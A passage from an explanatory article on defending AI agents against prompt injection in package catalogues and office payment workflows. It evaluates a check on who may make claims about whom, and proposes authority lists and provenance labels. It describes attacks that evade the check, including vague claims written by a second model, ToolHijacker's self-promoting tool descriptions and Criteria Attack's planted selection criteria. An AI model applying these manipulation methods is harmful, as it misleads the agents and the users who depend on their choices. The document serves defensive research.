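|---|---|---|
| Standing check, then removing one sentence | 130 | 0 |
| Removing every description | 131 | 40 |
| CaMeL, strict policy | 131 | 348 |

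The check added one model call and about 13% to the cost of a decision. The one attack that still worked included a second sentence in which the publisher made a claim about its own package.

The zero in the last column is good evidence that the check rarely interferes in this catalogue, though the true rate could be as high as about 1%. The count is zero partly because honest publishers seldom mention a rival. In a larger sample of 645 honest pairs, the check flagged only six. Results were weaker on the 13 other models, where removing the sentence failed to stop 44 of 426 successful attacks. But in 28 cases a model chose the attacker's package even after its whole description was removed, so some of the 44 were probably the models' own mistakes.

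Attackers can try to avoid the check by making vague claims. The researchers gave a second model full details of the defence and had it write claims that would pass. The claims did pass, but they were so indirect that they changed only 6 of 348 decisions.

The check does not catch two known attacks. In ToolHijacker, the attacker writes a description of its own tool that makes an agent likely to select it. The speaker is also the subject, so the rule admits every sentence. In Criteria Attack, the text supplies a criterion for choosing, such as a preference for packages with a feature that only the attacker's package has. The text makes no claim about any listed package, so the rule has no subject to check.

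The check can also remove true and important statements. If a developer warns that a rival's package contains a security hole, the warning fails the rule whether or not it is true. Louck and colleagues suggest adding recognised security teams to AUTHORITY for such warnings. Somebody then has to decide who belongs on the list, but that decision is at least public and open to challenge.

### Narrow trust in authors

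A company could apply standing to its own documents, with some changes. The rule that anyone may speak about themselves works badly for payments. A supplier's new account number is a claim about the supplier, so an intruder in the supplier's mailbox would pass the check. For facts that affect payments, the accounts office should name who has standing instead of relying on that rule.

| Statement | Who has standing |
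|---|---|
| The amount due on an invoice | The supplier who issued it |
| A supplier's bank account | The employee who keeps the supplier register, after phoning the supplier |
| The agent's payment limit | Two administrators together |
| Sales in Alice's region | Alice |

Software can combine this list with data tracking and rules about actions. Let R(a) be the people who may request an action a, and suppose the action uses the values x_1 to x_n, where x_i is a statement of kind p_i. The software allows the action only if

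requester ∈ R(a), and source(x_i) ∈ AUTHORITY(p_i) for every i

The clerk may request a payment and the supplier may state the amount, but the supplier's email can't provide the account number. Bob's summary may include revenue from Alice's report but not from Eve's. The model can read all these texts, but even if it mistakes who wrote them, it can't change the outcome of the check. This is probably the most defensible form of author-based trust, because the author's identity counts only for the subjects and actions where the author has a role, and ordinary software enforces those limits.

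Tracking systems could record who might have written each item. Costa and colleagues describe a label that lists every possible author instead of marking the item trusted or untrusted. When the agent combines two items, the new label includes everyone listed for either one. The software could then accept a revenue figure only if its label lists Alice alone.

Louck and colleagues tested standing only on catalogues, which record a publisher for every entry. Authorship is harder to establish in office documents, which can have several editors or contain pasted text. A company would also have to update the list as people change jobs. It would do best to start with the few facts that trigger payments or release confidential data.

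A thief who takes over Alice's account could still lie about her region's sales. But he couldn't use her account to change a supplier's bank details or raise the payment limit, as he might if the agent trusted every employee equally. To redirect a payment, he would need the account of the employee who keeps the supplier register, so the office should protect that account most carefully.
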